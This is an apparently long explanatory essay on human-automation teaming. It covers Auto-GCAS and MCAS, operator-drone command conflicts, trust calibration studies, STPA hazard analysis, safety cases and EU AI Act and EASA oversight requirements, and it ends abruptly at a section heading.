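The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which displays the closing chevrons, also takes control from the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to McDermott and colleagues, it pulls up at the last moment when the manoeuvre can still work. The manoeuvre takes a few seconds, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn.

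| | MCAS on the two flights | Auto-GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When one sensor shows too steep an angle | At the last moment when a pull-up can still avoid the ground |
| Warning that it is about to act | None | Closing chevrons |
| Result of a false activation | A push towards the ground | A climb the pilot didn't want |
| How it ends | Stops when the pilot trims, then can start again | Returns control once the aircraft is clear |

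The third row probably matters most. A false pull-up could spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft in close formation, but in most circumstances the pilot will survive it. A designer who gives a machine the power to override people should start with what happens when the machine is wrong.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would keep interrupting them. Auto-GCAS waits until almost no time is left, so it takes over only when a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. False alarms would also reduce pilots' trust in the system. McDermott and colleagues make minimising false alarms a requirement, citing a 2016 study by Lyons and others of trust in an Air Force collision avoidance system.

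In their guide, McDermott and colleagues say that automation must always remain subordinate to the operator, but also that designers should consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. These two rules are hard to reconcile. Auto-GCAS suggests a workable compromise, in which the machine has authority for the few seconds when a person could not respond and the pilot keeps it for the rest of the flight. That justification did not apply to MCAS at 5,000 feet, where the pilots had time to judge for themselves.

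### Breaking the cycle

Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a tug-of-war between a responder and a drone. The drone flies close to a river to get better pictures of the bank. Sunlight reflected from the water disturbs its sensors and makes its altitude readings fluctuate, which triggers a failsafe command to land where it is. The responder orders it to climb before it lands in the water. When the drone's autonomy resumes, the reflections trigger the failsafe again.

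The simplest remedy is a rule that sets whose command takes priority. Always giving the operator priority would save this drone, but it would have killed the unconscious F-16 pilot if his hand had been resting on the stick. Always giving the machine priority fails when a sensor is faulty. Giving the latest command priority favours whichever side can keep issuing commands without getting tired, and this is roughly the rule that applied on Flight 610.

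Software can also detect the cycle by counting how often the operator reverses the same automatic command. If MCAS had stopped after the captain had opposed it three times, it would have stopped more than five and a half minutes before the crash. But Ethiopian 302 had only four activations, so a third reversal would have come late. A lower limit would stop the system sooner, but it could also mistake ordinary corrections in rough air for a conflict. Counting is the wrong approach when the operator is mistaken. A spatially disoriented pilot may oppose a correct recovery several times, and the software would then switch off the system performing it.

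Once the software has detected a cycle, Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest limiting the drone's autonomy until the human restores it. This removes the competing command, but the operator must then be able to fly the drone herself. When the Ethiopian crew disabled the automatic trim, they also lost the electric trim they needed to recover the aircraft. A responder already managing four drones may not have the attention to fly a fifth, and if her radio link fails, nothing controls a drone without autonomy. Suspending only the disputed function is safer than suspending the drone's autonomy as a whole.

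Shared control by touch is meant to prevent the cycle. The person and the machine both apply force to the same control, so each can respond to the other continuously. In some cars, for example, the steering wheel turns gently towards the centre when the car drifts out of lane. The driver feels which way the machine is steering, without having to read anything, and can go along with the correction or overpower it.

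This works only if the force is light enough to resist and its meaning is clear. The Lion Air first officer could feel the 93 pounds of force on his control column, but he couldn't tell from it that the remedy was the trim switch under his thumb. Touch is also unsuitable over a slow connection. With the half-second delay in Johnson's competition, an operator would feel a push that the robot had already stopped making, and her response could start a new cycle.

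Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

A reasonable design for the drone over the river would detect the second reversal, suspend the landing failsafe and hold the drone at the height the responder chose. It would keep obstacle avoidance and the low-battery return running, and tell her which function it had suspended and why. If she then lost contact, the drone should move away from the water before turning the failsafe back on.

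## Calibrated trust: relying on the machine only when it is reliable

Calibrated trust, the remaining part of coordination, is trust that matches how reliable the machine is at a particular task in particular conditions. After glare from the water has twice made a drone start to land in a river, the responder has good reason to doubt its altitude readings but very little reason to doubt its battery gauge. She would lose a useful search tool if she stopped using the drone, but she may lose the drone itself if she keeps relying on it as before.

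### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting a sighting the machine reports or leaving the autopilot on. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and Lee and See equate it with the machine's capability.

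Trust is only one influence on reliance. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A responder may doubt a sighting but accept it because she is in the middle of a radio call and can't look at the video. Training her to be more sceptical would not help, because she already doubts the sighting.

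People misuse a machine when they rely on it beyond its abilities, and disuse it when they reject help it could have given. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

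Misuse can come from complacency, as at Tempe, or from automation bias. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to the machine even when contrary evidence is available. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

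### Right on average and wrong every time

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If a detector's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 50 percent but the operator's trust falls only from 80 percent to 75, her trust has poor resolution.

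Trust can also be more or less specific. An operator with highly specific trust doubts the altimeter over sunlit water, relies on it again over the trees, and trusts the battery gauge throughout. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" for trust that follows the machine's capability from moment to moment.

People can trust a system the right amount on average and still trust it in the wrong cases. Suppose a drone reports ten sightings. The five over shaded water are real, and the five over sunlit water are glare. The responder believes that brighter pictures are more reliable, so she gives each sunlit sighting a 90 percent chance of being real and each shaded one a 10 percent chance. Her average trust is 50 percent, which matches how often the software is right, but she accepts all five false sightings and rejects all five real ones. A questionnaire about her overall trust in the software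 would not detect this error.

### What a misleading score costs

Whether an operator should check a sighting depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose that accepting a false sighting wastes 10 minutes of searching, and that a check takes 2 minutes and catches every error. If the software is right with probability p, accepting without a check wastes 10 × (1 − p) minutes on average. This exceeds 2 minutes whenever p is below 80 percent, so the operator should check below that point and accept above it.

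Now suppose the software displays 90 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time. The operator accepts without checking because the displayed score implies an expected loss of 1 unit. The actual expected loss is 3 units, compared with 2 for a check. Over 100 such sightings, she can expect to lose 100 units more than if she had checked each one. A score that is too low is just as wasteful in this example. If the software displays 70 percent but is right 90 percent of the time, she loses 2 units on a check when accepting would have lost her 1 on average.

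Real checks miss errors, which changes the answer. The last column is for a check that catches only half of them.

| Chance that the software is right | Accept unchecked | Check that catches every error | Check that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |

With the weaker check, she should accept anything above 60 percent. At 70 percent, checking does more harm than good, and she needs a better check or better software. Checks are likely to be weak when the person and the machine do poorly on the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made participants more willing to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice. The participants' decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled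 with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

In a safety-critical system the threshold can be extremely high. If a wrong acceptance causes a loss of 1,000 units and a perfect check a loss of 2, the operator should check unless the software is right more than 99.8 percent of the time. At that threshold the software makes one error in 500 cases, so she can hardly judge from her own experience whether it is reliable enough to accept without checking.

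### The argument for better information

McDermott and colleagues want a machine to help operators calibrate their trust by showing its sources of information, how uncertain those sources are, and the limits of what it can do. The reasoning is attractive: an operator who knows when the machine is unreliable will check it then and leave it alone otherwise. This assumes that she:

- notices the information
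- can interpret it
- has time to act on it
- pays no penalty for checking.

Operators can miss information as basic as whether the automation is on. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of people riding together in a Tesla, describes a driver who thought Autopilot was already on when the experimenter asked for it to be turned back on. Earlier studies of Tesla drivers found the same confusion, which Endsley blames on a lack of noticeable audio warnings. The obvious remedy is a distinct sound whenever the automation switches off. However, an experiment at Volvo showed that a driver who notices everything relevant may still do nothing.

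### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 Volvo employees in a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track. For half an hour it followed another car at up to 70 km/h while the driver supervised. The car in front then swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning for 76 of the drivers, and 21 of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

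| Preparation | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| A two-page manual, and reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Training on the car's limits, and reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| The same, plus reminders to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The reminders did improve attention. Among 30 other drivers, who had no reminders and whose car braked by itself, more than a third looked away for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the first group with reminders, nobody looked away for that long. The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, and they had been told in the half-hour training that the car did not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer.

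Many of them were waiting for the car to act. One driver said afterwards that they had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same 76 drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between crashed. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before.

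In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' trust was not specific enough. They had good evidence that the car could hold its lane and keep its distance, and some treated this as evidence that it could avoid a rubbish bag. When asked why they trusted the car, several described how steadily it had driven. Victor and colleagues conclude that trust built up while driving may override what people learn in training. The argument for better information therefore also depends on operators believing what they have been told over what they have just experienced.

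The result has limits. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so a crash may have influenced the rating, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. A safety driver sat in the back, there was no other traffic, and some drivers said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody met the obstacle while driving manually, so the study can't show how many of the crashes automation caused. With 30 drivers in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from keeping hands on the wheel.

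Even so, 28 percent is far too many for a design that depends on the driver as its last defence. According to Victor and colleagues, the solution is either a car that never needs the driver to rescue it or one that makes it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares control throughout. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane keeping might make drivers steer more often and trust the car less. That may work, but it would be odd to worsen the car's lane keeping so that drivers notice it can't do another task.

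People may learn a machine's limits better by sharing the work with it. In simulations, Verhagen found what he calls first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they and the machine carry out actions together.

### Reading a confidence score

A confidence score seems easier to interpret than half an hour of training because it applies to the case at hand. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the score is wrong. Participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for all three groups of 42 people, but the average confidence it displayed differed between groups.

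| Average confidence displayed | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5% |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9% |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2% |

An error of ten points in either direction removed about two fifths of the benefit. Misuse, or following wrong advice, rose from 28 percent with correct scores to 41 percent with inflated ones. Only 26 percent of people who saw inflated scores realised that the scores were too high.

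In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice answer. This time 74 percent recognised the inflated confidence scores, and misuse fell. But people also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and began to reject good advice. Their final results were no better. Apparently they came to distrust the whole system, when they could have adjusted for the inaccurate confidence scores and kept using the answers.

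In the 2026 study *Learning to Trust*, participants saw only an AI's stated confidence, guessed whether its answer was right, and found out immediately. With practice, their guesses became more accurate and better calibrated, so people can learn to correct for a biased confidence score. But a responder rarely gets such feedback. If she rejects a real sighting, she may never learn that it was real.

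*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which overstating an AI's confidence made the decisions people made with it more accurate. This could happen when people are too reluctant to take advice that is better than their own judgement. In a cockpit, exaggeration would be dangerous because it would also make the pilot more likely to accept wrong answers.

Verbal cues about an AI's reliability are no easier to interpret than numbers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging lowered people's acceptance of AI answers without making their decisions more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites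 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their reliance on it more than a general account of its reasoning did.

A warning that the drone "often mistakes glare for a person" is therefore probably more useful than "confidence 71 percent". Designers should still test the percentage against real outcomes in each condition, and remove it where it is inaccurate. These experiments used quizzes and short tasks, so they provide little evidence of how a trained operator would treat a score she saw every day.

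### Time and penalties

At the Volvo track, 72 percent of drivers avoided the obstacle, so most had enough time. But a driver who waits to see whether the car will react uses up the seconds needed to steer. A warning, like the drone operator's veto, can also come too late to use. The Straits Times makes the same point about warfare, where systems that leave the decision to people can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it to minutes or even seconds.

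Designers can have the machine give some of the information earlier. A drone about to cross sunlit water can warn the responder that its sightings there will be doubtful, so that when the first one arrives, the responder has already decided to check it. When nobody could respond in time, the machine needs to be able to take a safe action on its own, as Auto-GCAS does.

Penalties are harder to see on a display. In Li and colleagues' study, participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's, so comparing the two took no extra effort. An operator at work may have a quota, or a supervisor who asks why she is slow. Suppose again that a check catches every error and sets the mission back 2 units, but the quota makes this feel like 4 to her. She will then check only when she thinks the software is less than 60 percent likely to be right. If she knows it is right 70 percent of the time,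 her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she will still rely on it wrongly, because accepting its answers unchecked sets the mission back 3 units on average and checking would set it back only 2.

Direct evidence on such penalties is thin, but there are reasons for concern. The Straits Times cites an eight-month study of a US technology company in which generative AI raised productivity but came with fatigue and weaker decisions. It also describes the "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for situations in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame when the whole system fails. An operator can therefore be penalised for stopping to check the machine, and penalised more heavily for not checking if the system then fails.

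Managers can allow time for checking in each job and treat a check that finds nothing as ordinary work. Engineers can make checks easier. If placing the picture beside the sighting cuts the effort of a check from 2 units to half a unit, it becomes worth checking anything below 95 percent.

### After an error

Researchers use the term "trust repair" for the recovery of trust after a failure. The aim should be accurate trust, which is sometimes lower than it was before the failure. If glare still causes altimeter errors, an apology that restores the responder's confidence in the altimeter does harm. A responder who doubts an alert that is false five times out of six doesn't need her trust repaired.

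In the Volvo study, 16 drivers experienced one failure halfway through the drive, when the car drifted into the next lane. Six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the obstacle, a rubbish bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered in that time, or that a lane-keeping error may teach people little about obstacles. Either explanation would weaken the case that a visible mistake keeps an operator alert.

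Efforts to correct overreliance can also go too far, as they did when Li and colleagues exposed the inflated scores. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that some of these efforts have backfired or turned overreliance into underreliance.

Lee and See's account of where trust comes from suggests a more careful way to repair it. People base trust on what the machine has done, how it works and what its designers built it for, and trust is more stable when it rests on more than one of these. A responder who knows only that the drone nearly landed in the river may stop using it altogether. If she also knows that reflected sunlight causes the fault, she can keep using the drone over land. After engineers fix the altimeter, she needs to hear what they changed and see it work over bright water. This is a sensible inference, but an experiment would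 have to compare this kind of repair with a simple apology or with saying nothing.

### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that existing questionnaires, developed for trust in people or in ordinary automation, may miss what is particular to teams. A person's general disposition can also be a misleading guide to how well they catch automation failures. In a 1993 study that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53 percent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 19 percent for low scorers.

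Inferring trust from behaviour can also mislead. In *Do you trust me?*, most drivers did not intervene when an apparently automated car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers gave no trust questionnaire and inferred from the inaction that the drivers trusted the system. They may have, but some drivers may have been too startled to move. Behaviour and self-reports can also diverge, as in Vogl and colleagues' study, where aviators' gaze changed but their trust ratings barely did.

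A better test counts separately how often people accept right advice and wrong advice. Suppose the software reports 100 sightings, 70 of them real, and two responders each accept 70. The first accepts 65 real sightings and 5 false ones. The second accepts 49 real and 21 false, the result expected from choosing at random. They rely on the software equally often, but at a loss of 10 units for each false sighting accepted, the first loses 50 units and the second 210. The test requires knowing which sightings were real, so it is easiest to run on recordings of missions whose outcome is known.

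## From concept to requirements, tests and a safety case

An engineer can't test "calibrated trust" or "common ground" as they stand, but can count how often operators accept false sightings. To build a machine to the framework, a design team has to turn each notion into a statement that the machine will either meet or fail. The team can start from the general requirements that McDermott and colleagues compiled for MITRE. These are deliberately broad, and McDermott and colleagues warn that some contradict each other, because no single system has to meet them all. This helps explain why they keep automation subordinate to the operator but also suggest giving it final authority over some urgent decisions. For each decision, the team has to choose whether the operator or the automation has final authority.

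### Interviewing the people who do the job

McDermott and colleagues begin by interviewing people who do the work now. They recommend at least three to five experts for each role, so that one or two people's experience doesn't skew the results. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager therefore needs at least nine interviews.

Each interview takes 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned machine and asks about the expert's hardest tasks and the automation she already uses. He spends the remaining 60 on questions linked to the framework's themes, pressing for real incidents. To learn what the machine should make observable, for example, he asks about a time she was confused about what her system was doing. For calibrated trust, he asks under what conditions the system usually gives unreliable information.

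Analysts then code the notes by labelling each answer with up to two or three relevant themes. In interviews about an Army planning tool, analysts applied the theme of directability to an answer that called for a way to override the software's analysis, because a dry creek bed on a route may be impassable after three days of rain.

The last step is to tailor the general requirements. One of them is that the operator can redirect the machine's tasks. McDermott and colleagues turn this into two requirements for an autonomous telescope: the operator can change the scan pattern, and she can redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome. A team can also start from the quotations, group similar ones and write a short statement of who wants what and why.

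The method is good at collecting knowledge that programmers lack, such as what rain does to a creek bed, but it is weaker on rare events. If one operator in ten has met a certain fault, there is a 73 percent chance that none of three interviewees has met it, and a 59 percent chance that none of five has. The experts are also imagining a machine they have never used. According to the guide, interviewers should reassure the experts that the machine won't replace them, but interviewers may not be able to keep that promise.

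### A requirement with a number in it

One general requirement is that the machine direct attention "with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively". An engineer can't test "enough". For a drone that is about to land, the earlier estimate was that an operator needs 17 seconds, counted from the moment the drone sends its alert to the moment her command takes effect. A margin of 3 seconds makes 20, and at 2 metres per second the drone descends 40 metres in that time. The requirement could therefore read:

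> The drone shall alert the operator at least 20 seconds before touchdown in any landing she has not ordered. In a descent at 2 metres per second, it shall send the alert while it is still at least 40 metres above the landing point.

The required height depends on the descent speed, so a drone descending at 3 metres per second must send the alert at 60 metres or higher. A drone that starts below the required height has to hover first or descend more slowly.

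The words "above the landing point" also matter because many drones measure height from where they took off. If the landing point is 8 metres higher than the takeoff point, a drone showing a height of 40 metres has only 32 metres left to descend, so the operator has 16 seconds, one second less than she needs.

The team has to test the machine and the people separately. To test the machine, the team logs the time of each alert and each touchdown over many descents, including some onto sloping ground and some in gusty wind. Any descent with less than 20 seconds' warning is a failure, even if the operator reacted fast enough. A drone that sent a landing alert every minute could pass this test, so the team also needs a limit on alerts that are not followed by a landing.

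Operators are tested in a simulator, where they do their ordinary work without knowing when an alert will come. A trial fails if the drone touches down before the operator's command takes effect, or if the operator stops the wrong drone.

This second test could easily show that 3 seconds is too small a margin. Suppose response times follow a bell curve with an average of 17 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds. About 23 percent of responses would then take longer than 20 seconds. To cover 95 percent of them, the drone would have to give 23.6 seconds' warning and send the alert at about 47 metres.

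The team must also decide how many trials to run. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of responses come in time, it needs 59 trials with no failures, or 93 with one. Those trials should involve many operators, because one expert's timely responses are weak evidence of how quickly her colleagues would respond.

*HIFuzz* (2023) describes a way to run such tests in stages. It adapts fuzz testing, in which engineers feed software many varied and often faulty inputs to see what goes wrong. In the first stage, simulated people operate simulated drones, which is cheap and puts nobody at risk. Real people then replace the simulated ones, and the last stage takes place in the real world. The developers report that each stage exposed weaknesses in their own drone system. For the landing requirement, the first stage could reveal a height calculation that goes wrong on a hillside,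 but not how long operators take to respond, because a programmer would have chosen the simulated operators' response times.

Some landings will never meet the requirement. A drone that loses a motor, for example, may have only a few seconds in the air, so the team should list such exceptions and specify what the drone does by itself in each.

### Advanced IMPACT

McDermott and colleagues also provide questions for judging an existing machine. Users rate each theme as high, medium or low, then describe what works and what is missing. MITRE tried this in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype control station developed by US military laboratories and allied countries. Its operators direct several uncrewed vehicles by calling plays, the rehearsed plans of the playbook approach.

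| Theme | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | After the operator calls a play, a progress bar shows how far the software has got and what it is doing, such as "retrieving routes" | Reasons for plays that the software starts by itself, and reasons why it can't meet the operator's preferences |
| Directability | She can quickly pause or cancel an active play, or start an inactive one | Faster ways to move vehicles between plays, and to cancel and recall plays |
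| Adaptability | The software reroutes vehicles around newly restricted airspace | A response to failed sensors: a vehicle carries on until the operator notices and steps in |

The plays that the software started by itself look like the most serious gap. They appeared in the list of active plays with no explanation, and the operator had to investigate why. The station was therefore less observable when it acted by itself than when it did what she had requested, even though she had more need of an explanation when it acted by itself.

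MITRE first gave people the questions as a written form, but their answers became shorter and less useful as they went on, so McDermott and colleagues now recommend an interview. The published results are excerpted comments, with no participant count or measure of performance. The comments provide a useful list of fixes, but a team would still have to test whether those fixes improve missions.

### Putting the person into the control loop

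To explain a play at the moment it starts, the software needs a record of its own reasons and of what the operator already knows. MAPE-K, the standard control loop for self-adaptive software such as Drone Response, has a suitable place for such records. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite a review by Bencomo and colleagues, which found that the models such software keeps while running include hardly anything about people, and extend each part of the loop to add this information. The last column of the table applies their additions to the landing drone.

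| Part of the loop | Ordinary version | Addition for teaming | Landing drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects data from sensors and software | Collects the person's goals, orders, workload and response times | Records that she has recently taken 22 seconds to respond |
| Analyse | Works out whether something needs to change | Gives her live and historical views, so that she can analyse too | Shows a countdown to touchdown and why the drone is landing |
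| Plan | Chooses the change | Lets her alter the plan, and plans changes to how the machine deals with her | Moves the alert up to 50 metres, which gives her 25 seconds; she picks a flatter landing point |
| Execute | Carries out the plan | Person and machine each carry out their part, and the machine requests help when its confidence is low | The drone descends while she clears people from the site |
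| Knowledge | Holds models of the system, its behaviour and its goals | Holds models that pass information to her and from her | Stores her response times and the landing point she chose |

Cleland-Huang and colleagues also want designers to specify how often each piece of data must update, because people and machines work at different speeds. If the height on the operator's screen updates every 5 seconds, a drone descending at 2 metres per second may be up to 10 metres lower than she thinks.

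They illustrate the design with six models from their own Drone Response system. They had prototyped all six but integrated only some into the full system, and they describe the paper as a vision backed by examples. Their formal user studies took place in a simulator. They did not compare the extended loop with an ordinary one or any other design, so a team that adopts it would have to find out whether the extra models are worth the work to build and maintain.

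### Looking for hazards

Experts can more easily describe what they want from a machine than how working with it might kill someone. Hazard analysis searches systematically for those dangers. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem and looks beyond the reliability of individual parts. This matters in accidents like Lion Air 610, where a sensor was faulty but MCAS then did what its designers had programmed it to do.

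STPA has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback returns.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write requirements that prevent it.

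*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) uses an example from *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021). In the example, software proposes plans for a fleet of drones and an operator approves them. One unsafe command is an approval given too late for the plan to still serve the mission. This could happen because the software revises its plan too often. If it produces a new plan every 30 seconds and the operator needs 40 seconds to review one, she will never approve a current plan. No component has failed, so an analyst who listed only component failures would miss the problem.

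In *Hazard analysis for human-on-the-loop interactions in sUAS systems*, Vierhauser and colleagues (2021) observe that traditional safety analysis pays little attention to hazards that users cause or contribute to. For small drones with a human on the loop, they identified the points where person and system interact, the factors that can make each one hazardous, and ways to reduce the danger. They arranged the hazards in trees. In a tree for a drone that lands on somebody, one branch might describe an operator who doesn't cancel the landing in time because another window hides the alert, and end with a remedy such as a tone.

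They checked the trees against recent drone incidents and had six experts use them to identify hazards in various scenarios. The trees covered a wide variety of uses and stimulated the experts' thinking about safety. This is modest evidence, since experts can find a checklist helpful even if it doesn't prevent any accidents. But a tree takes little effort to consult, and a team with no experience of drone accidents would otherwise have to identify hazards from scratch.

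### Two safe actions that cause a collision

Standard STPA examines one controller's commands at a time. Kopeikin and colleagues think it needs more guidance for controllers that work together, and they extend it to cover unsafe combinations of commands. They also define nine ways collaborating controllers affect each other, including transfers of authority and "cognitive alignment", which is close to common ground.

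Suppose a drone is flying towards a crane. It can pass safely by moving 5 metres to the left, and there is a wall 8 metres to its left. Its obstacle sensor only faces forwards. The responder sees the crane on the video at about the same time as the drone detects it.

| Drone moves 5 metres left | Responder orders 5 metres left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hits the crane |
| Yes | No | Passes the crane, 3 metres from the wall |
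| No | Yes | Passes the crane, 3 metres from the wall |
| Yes | Yes | Starts to move 10 metres and hits the wall after 8 |

An analyst who assessed the drone and the responder separately would approve both sidesteps. The danger in the first row is the opposite, since each partner may leave the crane to the other.

Giving the responder's commands priority wouldn't help if the drone had already moved when her order arrived. It would be better if both commands specified a place instead of a distance. If each one means "fly 5 metres to the left of the original path", the drone can carry out both and still end up in the same safe position.

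The order of events can also be unsafe. If the responder releases manual control 2 seconds before the drone takes over, a drone moving at 5 metres per second travels 10 metres with nothing controlling it. The drone should therefore confirm that it has control before the radio controller releases control.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two controllers with one possible action each give four combinations, as in the table, while two with two actions each give 16, and three with four actions each give 4,096. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin (2024) developed an algorithm that keeps the number manageable and automates part of the search. He applied the extended method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, and it found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but Kopeikin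 was testing his own method, and a second analysis of any system tends to find something new.

Designers seem to be moving towards these harder cases. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found that those in systems not yet in service were more complex than those already in use, though they don't claim that the sample is representative. They also complain that hardware, software and people are currently analysed separately, and often too late to change the design. Ole Andreas Alsos, who co-edited a book on automation in shipping and other industries, similarly argues in Aarset's *Book Review* (2026) that checking safety at the end of development is no longer enough.

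### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with a main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) applies the idea to small drones.

For the landing drone, the main claim might be that an operator can stop an unwanted landing before the drone reaches the ground. This claim depends on four smaller ones.

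| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert comes at least 20 seconds before touchdown | Logs of test descents | A landing point higher than any in the tests |
| The operator responds in time | Surprise alerts in a simulator | More drones per operator than in the trials |
| Her command reaches the drone | Radio tests at the edge of the working area | A building that blocks the signal |
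| The drone is safe after it stops descending | Hazard analysis of hovering at low height | A battery too weak to hover |

The last column is the most useful part for the customer. If each operator had four drones in the trials but the customer assigns six, the trials no longer support the second claim, even though the software hasn't changed. The safety case therefore applies only to a particular team of people and machines working under stated conditions, and the customer has to check it again when those conditions change.

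Evidence from other settings helps only if it is relevant to the system being assessed. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) discuss electric aircraft that take off vertically and divide roles between pilot and machine in new ways, and they hold that showing such aircraft to be safe requires a body of relevant and reproducible research. By that standard, an experiment on students with a joystick can suggest what to test in a cockpit but can't replace the cockpit test.

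### What the authorities ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop.

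Much of this matches observability, calibrated trust and directability. The article does not require the machine to model the person or plan jointly with her, so a well-designed on-the-loop system could comply. It also sets no numerical requirements. The safeguards must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a designer has to work out that "effectively" means 20 seconds for one drone and something else for another.

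These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and the later date to AI in products that other European safety laws already regulate.

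Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most aircraft and cars. The Act leaves those to their own safety laws and obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The authority to monitor for new aviation rules is therefore the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning puts human-AI teaming at level 2, between assistance to a person at level 1 and advanced automation at level 3. It divides level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the machine helps the user reach her own goal, follows a division of tasks fixed in advance, and reports what it has done. The two need not share situation awareness. In collaboration, the user and machine work towards a shared goal, share situation awareness, and can change their strategy and the division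 of tasks as they go.

A drone that searches the grid it was given and reports sightings would be at level 2A. If it could propose a different search after hearing about the boat, and agree with the responder on who checks the video, it would be at level 2B, which is close to what this framework means by teaming. Level 2B is much harder to test. If four tasks can each go to either partner, there are 16 possible divisions of work, and a safety case has to cover every one that the team might adopt. In November 2025, EASA took a step towards formal rules by publishing proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

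### One pilot in the cruise

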